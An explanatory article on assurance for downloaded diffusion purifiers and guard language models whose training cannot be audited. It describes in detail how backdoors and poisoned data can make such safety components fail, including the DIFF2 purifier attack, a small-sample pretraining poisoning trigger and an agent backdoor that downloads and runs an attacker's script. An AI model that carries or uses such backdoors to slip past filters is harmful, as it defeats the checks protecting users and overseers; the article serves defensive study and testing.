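# Assurance for third-party generative models used as safety components when their training cannot be audited

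## What is the developer relying on, and what is hidden?

A safety component is a part of a system that is meant to prevent harm, or whose failure would allow it. (European Union law defines the term more narrowly.) Developers often use a generative model, a neural network that produces images or text, for this purpose, and often someone else trained it. Here, "developer" means the party that builds a system around the model, and "supplier" means the party that trained, altered or distributed it. The developer can run the model and in many cases has a complete copy, but cannot inspect the training that shaped its behaviour. Assurance is the evidence that would justify relying on the component despite this.

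Suppose a developer sells software that sorts photographs by what they show. An attacker can make the classifier, the network that assigns the label, get a photograph wrong by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The developer therefore decides to clean every image before it reaches the classifier, using a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into data by removing noise step by step. The developer finds one on Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can post model files. The file is called 256x256_diffusion_uncond.pt and is 2.21 gigabytes. OpenAI trained the original on ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled photographs, but an individual account, devilops, posted this copy in *openai-guided-diffusion*, in one step with the comment "initialize with openai guided diffusion". The hub displays the word "Safe" next to the file, with a list of three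 program functions that the file calls when a computer loads it. The label applies to that loading code, not to what the network will do to a photograph. There is no sign that anything is wrong with the copy, but the developer would have few ways to tell if something were.

Researchers reuse the same model in much the same way. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put OpenAI's 552-million-parameter ImageNet model in front of an ordinary classifier and retrained neither.

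### How the cleaning works

A diffusion model starts from a recipe for spoiling images. Given a clean image $x$, the noisy version at timestep $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. With pixel values between −1 and 1 and $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the image keeps about 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. At the last timestep only noise remains.

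To train the model, the supplier takes an image, picks a timestep at random, adds the noise and has a network, the denoiser, estimate that noise from the noisy image alone. The supplier then adjusts the denoiser's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Sampling reverses the process, starting with pure noise and applying the denoiser over many timesteps. Carlini and colleagues describe each step as estimating the finished image and then averaging that estimate with the current noisy image. The noising formula and the sampling loop are short and public, and everything particular to one diffusion model is in the denoiser's weights.

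Adversarial purification starts the backward process from a lightly noised input instead of pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the diffusion version of the method:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{diff}(\tilde{x},\, t^*))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the incoming and possibly manipulated image, $\mathrm{diff}$ adds noise up to a small timestep $t^*$, and $\mathrm{denoise}$ runs the sampling loop from $t^*$ back to zero. The classifier receives only $\hat{x}$. If $t^*$ is too small, the attacker's changes survive (at $t^* = 0$ the output is the manipulated image), and if it is too large, the noise also erases the subject of the photograph and the denoiser generates a different one. Much of the method's appeal is that it assumes nothing about the form of the attack and leaves the classifier unchanged. Against AutoAttack,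 a standard battery of attacks, Nie and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 5.44 percentage points on the small images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark and up to 7.68 on ImageNet over classifiers trained on manipulated images.

They also proved that clean and manipulated images become statistically harder to tell apart as noise accumulates, but that theorem covers only the noising half of the method, which doesn't use the downloaded network. A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but the limit starts at the size of the attacker's change and grows from there, so it cannot show that the change has been removed. Only experiments on particular networks support the claim that the denoiser returns a harmless image. The word "purification" also overstates the effect, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers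 seldom restore the classifier's original response and more often smooth the disturbance into a stable direction.

### Language models as filters and judges

In products that handle text, a counterpart to the purifier is the guard model, or guardrail. This is a separate language model that checks the user's input, the main model's output, or both, and passes or blocks the text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes safety classifiers as a primary layer of defence for OpenAI's own language models and those of others.

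Several guard models are open-weight, meaning the supplier publishes the weights for download. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025 in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it sorts prompts and responses into safe, controversial and unsafe, and one variant checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, reads the developer's written policy and reasons about the content before giving a verdict. In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a model of 3 billion parameters that handles text and images. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral, 2026) presents it as a way to express moderation policies as plain yes-or-no questions. According to *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026), the program compares the model's scores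 for the words "yes" and "no", converts them into a number between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold of 0.5. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, also covers Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Ai2's WildGuard.

Researchers also use the same models to judge other models. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to grade the safety of answers. The Qwen team used its guard model's verdicts as a training signal for another language model. A fault that lets harmful text through when the model is used as a filter could, when it is used as a judge, distort published safety scores or the behaviour of a model trained on its verdicts.

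### Backdoors, poisoned data and plain mistakes

A purifier or a guard model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody placed in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small language model and questions about capital cities. Further training, or fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer correctly even when the user suggests something false, so it answers "Lima" to a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. But in a fraction of the training examples, a short odd phrase precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The finished model therefore answers this user correctly unless the phrase is present, in which case it answers "Quito". Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's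 intended wrong result, is close to 1.00, while its accuracy on untriggered questions stays at about 0.88. A developer testing the model would have to guess the phrase to find it.

Triggers need not be fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which traces the idea back to a 2013 paper by Geigel, mentions triggers made of fragments scattered over a conversation, and one where fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger. Backdoors can also be planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The makers of Gaperon-8B, the research model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), deliberately planted a harmless one at that stage that switches the model's output from English to French in response to nine tokens (word fragments) of Latin. A similar backdoor could make a content filter pass forbidden text, or make a purifier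 give the classifier an image that fools it. Li, Pang and colleagues built diffusion models that do the latter in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*.

In Li and colleagues' main scenario, a malicious supplier publishes a doctored diffusion model. The victim downloads it, confirms that it performs as advertised, and places it in front of a classifier that the supplier has never seen. They call the scenario highly realistic and cite news of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. That figure deserves some caution because a malicious model file may carry hostile code that runs on loading, a different fault from hidden behaviour in the weights.

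An honest supplier can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes traditional attacks as ones in which outsiders poison the training data and the company that provides the model is the victim. Shieldstral was widely exposed to this risk, because 45.2 million of the 54.1 million samples behind it came from open-source text datasets. Calvi and colleagues had a language model check the labels and dropped the samples on which it disagreed. This is a sensible way to catch wrong labels, but a poisoned sample whose label looks right would pass. Nobody has reported poison in this collection. Li and colleagues also consider a variant in which the developer downloads a sound model and fine-tunes it on poisoned data.

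Ordinary errors can weaken a safety model without any attacker. Calvi and colleagues note that many public safety datasets label harmless text as harmful or the reverse, and the Qwen team admits to noise in its own labels. The resulting weaknesses can be large. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to a chatbot, the Qwen team measured an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms; 100 is perfect) of 51.3 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Its own 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 or 82.8, depending on whether "controversial" counted as unsafe. Such errors show up in tests because nothing conceals them, but an attacker can look for them too. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, which uses smooth, natural-looking changes, cut the accuracy of two standard purification methods on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% without a backdoor.

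All of these faults reach the developer as numbers in a file, but the evidence about them differs. For example, a supplier's good reputation makes malice less likely but doesn't reduce the risk that a public training dataset was poisoned.

### Why the developer cannot audit the training

The direct remedy would be to examine the training data, the code and each stage at which somebody changed the weights. The first obstacle is cost. Li and colleagues say people download diffusion models because training a good one is prohibitively expensive, and a developer who could afford to repeat the training would have had little need to download the model.

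Suppliers also withhold much of the material, for commercial reasons or because licences and privacy rules forbid sharing it. Even a good technical report does not replace this material. The Qwen team discloses that its training set has over 1.19 million samples, how they divide among languages, and which methods produced them, but an auditor would need the samples themselves to check whether any contained a trigger.

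Many files on public hubs lack even a description. On Hugging Face, one copy of OpenAI's diffusion software, converted to another format by a user, came with two lines of explanation. A third party trained OpenAI's model for 512-pixel images for 8,100 more steps, and the entry for evaluations in Hugging Face's *512x512 diffusion (unconditional ImageNet)* reads "None". Such uploaders are a sizeable group. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hub's download records, attributes 38.7% of the total in one breakdown of image models to users without an affiliation.

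The last example also shows how responsibility spreads across successive trainers. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 and fine-tuned it into Llama Guard, which a separate project then fine-tuned into Aegis-Guard. Models can also influence later models through training data. *ExpGuard* describes another safety classifier that learned from labels by OpenAI's GPT-4. For Qwen3Guard, several older Qwen models voted on the labels, a translation model produced much of the non-English text, and some of the sample responses came from models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A full audit would have to trace each of these sources. Shieldstral's weights are a blend of three models in proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so no single training run produced them.

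Even if a supplier handed over everything and the auditor could afford to train the model again, the result would probably not match the original. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the sum. Graphics processors split each sum among many units, which may finish in a different order every time, and the small differences grow over the many updates in training. The order of the data and the noise in each example are also random. Unless the supplier recorded and fixed all of this, including the hardware and software versions, an honest repetition produces a model that behaves similarly but has different weights. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether it comes from rounding or from tampering.

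### Four claims, and the access each one needs

A developer who calls a downloaded model trustworthy might mean that it is the file the supplier released, that the supplier trained it as stated, that it behaves well on ordinary inputs, or that it behaves well on every input, including those an attacker chooses. How well the developer can check each of these depends on their access to the model. Black-box access, such as through a paid online service, only lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, which a download provides, means having the full weights and architecture. Neither type of access includes the training records, meaning the data, code, settings and intermediate versions.

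| Claim | Queries only | Weights | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the file the supplier released | Weak hints from matching outputs | Sufficient, given a trustworthy fingerprint from the supplier | Not needed |
| The supplier trained it as stated | Can expose some false statements | Can expose more of them | Needed, along with proof that they belong to this file |
| It behaves well on ordinary inputs | Sufficient, within sampling error | Same tests, under the developer's control | Help to explain failures |
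| It behaves well on every input | Cannot cover the inputs | Allow a search for triggers and attempts at proof | Can reveal a cause of trouble, cannot exclude all trouble |

The claim about the file is the easiest to check. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if a single bit of the file does. Picone, in *guided_diffusion / 256x256_diffusion.pt*, posted a file with a name similar to the one in the opening example, and the hub displays its hash. That hash identifies only the file Picone uploaded. The developer can use it to check whether the file is OpenAI's model only if OpenAI, or someone who reliably has the original, publishes a hash to compare. File size doesn't help, because a doctored model of the same design would be the same size. At four bytes per parameter, 552 million parameters take up 2.21 gigabytes, which is the size of both the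 devilops copy and the one that ydshieh, in *256x256_diffusion_uncond_from_blended_diffusion*, uploaded under the same file name. Converting a file to another format changes its hash even when every weight is intact, so the developer must then compare the weights themselves. With an online service, the developer has no file to check, and the supplier can replace the model overnight.

To show that the model works on ordinary inputs, the developer needs a good sample of the photographs or messages that the product will receive, and enough time to test them. More testing of the same kind does not show that the model works on every input. An attacker needs only one image that makes it fail, and the number of possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 470,000 digits, because each image contains 196,608 values with 256 possible levels.

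An authentic file, an accurate training history and excellent test results do not together show that a model behaves well on every input, because a few poisoned samples in an otherwise respectable dataset may still have left a trigger in the model. With a proof of good behaviour on every input, the developer would not need to know who trained the model or how. Such a proof requires a definition of good behaviour that covers every input, and none is available for these components. A purifier should return the clean version of a photograph, but an arbitrary grid of pixels has no clean version. A filter should block harmful content, and the Qwen team needed a "controversial" label because safety policies differ on what counts as harmful. A developer can therefore prove only narrower claims, for instance that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer on a given photograph.

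## How can a hidden trigger work in a safety model?

A trigger works only if the attacker can put it in one of the model's inputs. A diffusion model has up to three: the random noise from which sampling starts, the text prompt (if the model takes one) and the input image. Researchers have built backdoors for all three, but an attacker who wants to get past a purifier can use only the input image.

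### Where a trigger can enter a diffusion model

The earliest attacks put the trigger in the starting noise. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering nine attacks on diffusion models, traces this work to BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, both from 2023. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to the noise, and the backdoored model then produces a picture the attacker chose in advance, where a clean model would produce a new one. Later attacks extended the idea to more advanced models (VillanDiffusion) and to invisible patterns (InviBackdoor).

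Text-to-image models can also receive a trigger through the prompt. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character. When a prompt about a dog contains it, the model draws a cat. Other attacks change the picture's style or stamp a fixed pattern on it. Early attacks on diffusion models required control over the training or sampling procedure, but *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, a 2023 workshop paper, found that contaminated training data was enough to make a model draw pictures that did not match their prompts.

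Research on triggers in an input image is more recent. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) attacks diffusion models that learn to extract useful features from images as well as to generate them. The trigger is a small patch in the corner of the image that makes the backdoored model produce a fixed picture, such as a cartoon girl. The attack succeeded on 87% to 95% of triggered images, depending on the datasets. Success also depended on the sampler, the procedure that turns the denoiser's estimates into a finished image. With identical weights, the success rate was 92.4% with a 1,000-step sampler and 72.2% with a different, 50-step sampler. The developer normally chooses the sampler, so a rate measured with one sampler may not hold for another.

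Image triggers also work on diffusion models that generate text. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a black patch on the input image set off the backdoor in 92.5% of cases, and the backdoor never fired without the patch. Published defences already exist against each kind of trigger, and *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists examples for starting noise, prompts and image inputs.

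An attacker cannot use two of these routes against a purifier. The developer adds the noise on their own machine, and an unconditional model such as OpenAI's ImageNet model takes no prompt, so the attacker contributes only the photograph. Li and colleagues tried two ways of adapting TrojDiff, a starting-noise attack, to purifiers. One version fooled the classifier on 61.1% of triggered images, but cut its accuracy on ordinary images to 59.0%, from about 89% with a clean purifier. The other fooled it on 76.5% of triggered images but cut its accuracy on ordinary images to 23.4%. A developer who tested either version would see that something was wrong.

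### How a trigger survives cleaning

Li and colleagues therefore designed DIFF2, an attack specifically for purifiers. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, and published the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The paper remains the main study of backdoors in diffusion models used as defences.

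The attack has two aims. Let $x$ be an ordinary image and $x_r$ the same image with the trigger added. As before, $\mathrm{diff}$ adds noise up to a small timestep $t^*$ and $\mathrm{denoise}$ removes it. The attacker wants

$$\mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{diff}(x,\,t^*)) \approx x$$

$$\mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{diff}(x_r,\,t^*)) \sim p^{\star}$$

where $p^{\star}$ is a range of outputs that the attacker chooses, in this case images that the classifier gets wrong. The first line keeps the model useful, so that the developer accepts it, and the second makes it fail when the trigger is present. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the classifier has to give one particular label.

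An obvious way to reach the second aim is to train the denoiser to turn images carrying a harmless mark, the trigger, into ones that fool the classifier. Li and colleagues tried this with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The attack succeeded on 87.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, and training often collapsed. They attribute these problems to a conflict between the denoiser's two tasks, which are to return ordinary images unchanged and to turn marked images into something else.

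DIFF2 avoids the conflict by using a trigger that is itself harmful, a faint pattern that would fool a classifier even without a purifier. A clean purifier removes the pattern along with the noise. The backdoored purifier has learned to restore this one pattern as if it were part of the photograph. It therefore does nearly the same job for every image, returning what came in, and its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

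The triggered image is a blend of the photograph and the pattern $r$:

$$x_r = (1-w)\,x + w\,r$$

By default, the pattern covers the whole image with a weight $w$ of 0.05. If the pattern stays within the normal range of pixel values, it changes each colour value by at most about 13 of 255 levels. This change is faint, but larger than the 8 levels that Li and colleagues allowed the ordinary attacks in the same experiments.

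Noise can hide a faint pattern from a person without hiding it from the denoiser, because a network that has learned the pattern can combine evidence from all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while a pattern of values of plus or minus 1, blended in at 5%, changes each colour value by only about 0.05. But if the network adds up the values, flipping the sign wherever the pattern is negative, the pattern contributes about 146 to the total and the noise typically about 18 in either direction. This calculation is rough because the photograph also affects the sum.

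Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the statistical distance between the outputs a clean model already produces for triggered images and the outputs the attacker wants. If that distance is small, a little further training should be enough to close it. The bound makes the attack plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

### How well the attack works

The main experiments used three sets of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 categories. CelebA contains about 203,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which Li and colleagues reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into eight categories. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The results below are for untargeted attacks on DDPM, the standard form of diffusion model.

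| Dataset | Wrong answers on triggered images, clean purifier | Wrong answers on triggered images, backdoored purifier | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean purifier | Accuracy on ordinary images, backdoored purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% | 81.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 94.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| CelebA | 37.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

The success rates with the clean purifier include errors the classifier would have made anyway, because any wrong answer counts as a success for an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gets 10.8% of ordinary images wrong, so with a clean purifier the trigger adds less than one percentage point. On CelebA it adds almost 13 points, so some of its effect remains even with a clean purifier.

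Targeted attacks avoid this problem. On CIFAR-100, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 0.8% of triggered images with a clean purifier and to 77.2% with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 10.4%, which is close to the share of test images in any one category, to 78.4%. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar for three other forms of diffusion sampling, with untargeted success between 82.3% and 83.1%.

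The backdoored purifier also continued to stop other attacks. Li and colleagues tested it against AutoAttack and against PGD, a standard method that improves a harmful change step by step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images manipulated with PGD was 86.3% with the clean purifier and 84.5% with the backdoored one, compared with 86.1% and 83.9% for AutoAttack. The largest drop for any form of sampling was 2.9 points. A developer without the clean original for comparison would probably attribute such a difference to normal variation between models.

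The headline CIFAR-10 figures seem to describe a stronger version of the attack than the default one. Attackers do not know which classifier the developer will use, so they design the trigger against a stand-in. Li and colleagues name a single small network, ResNet-18, as their default stand-in, but in their later comparison that setting reaches 78.6%, while a trigger designed against three networks reaches 81.7%. The gap is larger for targeted attacks, at 67.5% with one network and 78.4% with three.

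In another experiment, the triggered images went directly to the classifier, a ResNet-50, without passing through the purifier. The trigger fooled it on 82.1% of them, almost the same rate as with the backdoored purifier in place. The backdoor therefore switches off the purifier's protection for one pattern and leaves it on for everything else, without making the trigger itself more powerful.

Changing the purifier's settings did not help much. The attack succeeded around 78% of the time whether the developer noised the image for 25 timesteps or for 125, and 88.9% of the time when the purifier removed all the noise in one step instead of many. The size of the trigger mattered more. A pattern of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area of a CIFAR-10 image, succeeded only about 10% of the time, which is no better than the classifier's ordinary error rate. The attacker therefore needs control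 over the whole image file, and a small sticker on a physical object would probably not be enough for this version of the attack. The 5-by-5 patch does work, but it lowers ordinary accuracy, which testing could reveal.

Li and colleagues tried several other triggers with similarly poor results. In untargeted attacks, triggers that warp the image succeeded on 64.3% of images and triggers that blend in an unrelated picture succeeded on 47.2%, with ordinary accuracy at about 81% for both. Using a separate trigger for each image cut ordinary accuracy to 47.6%. These failures are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that a backdoor in a purifier is hard to hide unless its trigger has a particular form. But they come from one team testing alternatives to its own method, and a more determined attacker might do better.

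The same backdoor also lowers the accuracy that a purifier can mathematically guarantee for triggered images. Li and colleagues propose a statistical test to detect the backdoor and report mixed results with several countermeasures.

### Does the choice of classifier matter?

One of the developer's few advantages is that the attacker does not know the classifier, so it matters how well a trigger designed against one network works on another. Li and colleagues designed triggers against ResNet-18 and tested them on four different classifiers, first on CIFAR-10 and then on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images.

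| Developer's classifier | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label | ImageNet, any wrong label | ImageNet, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| DLA-34 | 79.3% | 72.1% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| Vision transformer | 35.4% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 41.6% |

The first three classifiers are convolutional networks, which, like ResNet-18, analyse small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine the results. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates all of them to one another. On CIFAR-10 the targeted attack had a 10.4% success rate against the vision transformer. Li and colleagues measured the same rate for a ResNet-50 with a clean purifier, so the attack achieved nothing. The backdoored denoiser still passes the pattern to the classifier, but the vision transformer is less vulnerable to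 it. Even without a purifier, the same trigger fooled it only 38.7% of the time.

Using a vision transformer as the classifier gives less protection against a backdoored purifier when the attacker prepares for it. When the attacker included a vision transformer among the stand-ins, the success rate against vision transformers rose from 35.4% to 57.3% for untargeted attacks and from 10.4% to 36.5% for targeted ones. In another test, a stronger pattern ($w$ of 0.10 instead of 0.06) raised the untargeted success rate from 30.4% to 50.7%, even though the only stand-in was ResNet-18.

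The advantage was also smaller on ImageNet, where the targeted attack worked on 41.6% of images. Li and colleagues suggest that larger and more complex images give the attacker more features to exploit. However, they report 89.4% ordinary accuracy for ResNet-50 in this test, well above what that network usually reaches on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The test was probably easier, so its figures may not carry over to the full dataset.

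### Poisoned images in fine-tuning

In these experiments, the attacker altered the diffusion model directly. Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the developer fine-tunes a clean model on contaminated images. When 0.3% of the fine-tuning images carried the trigger, the attack succeeded against the finished purifier on 41.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The success rate rose to 74.9% at 1% contamination and 79.1% at 2%. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 89.0% throughout.

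CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if the developer used all of them, poisoning 0.3% would take only 150 images. Each poisoned image is a normal photograph with a faint pattern over it. Checking labels would not catch them, because this kind of diffusion training does not use labels. A developer can end up with a backdoor this way even after confirming that the downloaded file is authentic.

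### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

A language model's supplier has the same problem on a much larger scale, since pretraining uses text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more.

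Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

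The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that gibberish is easy to measure. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for the task. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They gave each model 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

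The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The models also learned the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. The number is only "near-constant", because with 250 documents the smallest model learned the behaviour later and less strongly than the others.

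A second set of experiments used fine-tuning and comes closer to what a safety model does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its online service.

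The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The pretraining experiments also stopped before post-training, the later stages in which a supplier turns a raw language model into a useful product. There was some reason to expect these stages to weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and the attack success rate slowly declined as they continued training the model on clean text.

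### Do backdoors survive the later stages of training?

Whether later training removes backdoors matters for guard models because more than one organisation may train the same model in turn, as happened with Aegis-Guard. If later training reliably removed them, a developer would not have to worry much about the first stage of training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

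The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate was low before post-training because the raw model had not yet learned the format of agent requests. A test of the raw model could therefore have missed a backdoor that appeared after someone else's clean training.

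These percentages are higher than the risk in a single encounter because Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the model issued the malicious command at least once. They argue that this is the relevant measure because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

The 92.7% success rate was for an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. A rare string of unusual punctuation marks succeeded in only 10.5% of cases. With the file-path trigger, success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Without a trigger, the models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

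The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, and the largest model still sometimes issued the command when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. This result is the best available evidence that a small amount of poison can survive post-training, although it comes from single training runs on a model much smaller than those in commercial use.

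Guard models and judges are language models that suppliers train by similar methods, so the same attacks should in principle work on them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), cited by Souly and colleagues, poisoned the data used to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

### How real is the threat?

Li and colleagues treat the 2024 press report of malicious models on Hugging Face as a sign that attacks through shared models are becoming practical, but they do not claim that any of those models had a backdoor in its weights. A model file can be malicious simply because it contains hostile code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker can write such code without knowing any machine learning, and a scanner can look for it. The report is good evidence that people upload hostile files to public hubs, but not that they tamper with a network's behaviour.

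Researchers created all the weight backdoors in these studies, including the harmless Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B. None of the studies documents a criminal or a government using a weight backdoor against a real product. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because an attack can look like an ordinary error. A victim of DIFF2 would see a photograph with the wrong label, which also happens about one time in ten without an attack, and would have little reason to suspect the purifier.

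Backdoor attacks on purifiers are probably rare, partly because there may be hardly any deployed systems to attack. Li and colleagues say that the defensive uses of diffusion models they studied are still at the research stage. An attacker may also have easier options, such as the TARO attack, which needs no backdoor. A backdoor is convenient because one fixed pattern works on many images and the attacker doesn't need to know the developer's classifier, but the attacker must first persuade the developer to use a doctored model or contaminated training images.

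There is more reason for concern with language models, because companies already use guard models in products and an outsider can try to poison the web text they are trained on without contacting the supplier. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would contaminate about 0.27% of DOLMA, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, though it is an estimate of what is possible and not a report of an actual attack.

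Anthropic is more optimistic about defenders' prospects. It argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into a particular training set, not the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can examine both the dataset and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. This advantage belongs mostly to the supplier, because a developer who downloads a guard model usually receives only the finished weights and has to rely on the supplier to have searched the data.

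## What does it show if the model passes its tests?

A developer who has only the finished weights can still run the model on as many photographs or messages as they like and count the failures. Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs that the product receives. If the developer picks $n$ of those inputs independently, the chance that the model handles all of them correctly is

$$(1-p)^n$$

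For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this comes to 0.0497. A model that fails once in 1,000 inputs would therefore get through 3,000 tests without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse model would do so even less often. A developer who sees no failures can reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence. For other rates, the condition $(1-p)^n < 0.05$ gives

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

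The exact minimum is 2,995 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests.

The 95% describes how reliably the procedure would expose a model that bad, not the probability that this particular model is good. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

Few safety components pass a long test without a failure. The classifier that Li and colleagues used misclassified about one in ten ordinary images even with a clean purifier. When failures occur, a developer can estimate the failure rate with a margin of error, or define failure more narrowly, for example as passing a message from a short list of severe categories. Each failure makes the test longer. With one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

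### Conditions behind the number

The tests must come from the inputs that the product will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a conventional program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A filter that passes 3,000 customer-service messages may do much worse on a forum full of slang. The tests must also be independent, or the developer must account for any correlation between them, a problem that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses. For example, 3,000 frames from one video provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate photographs.

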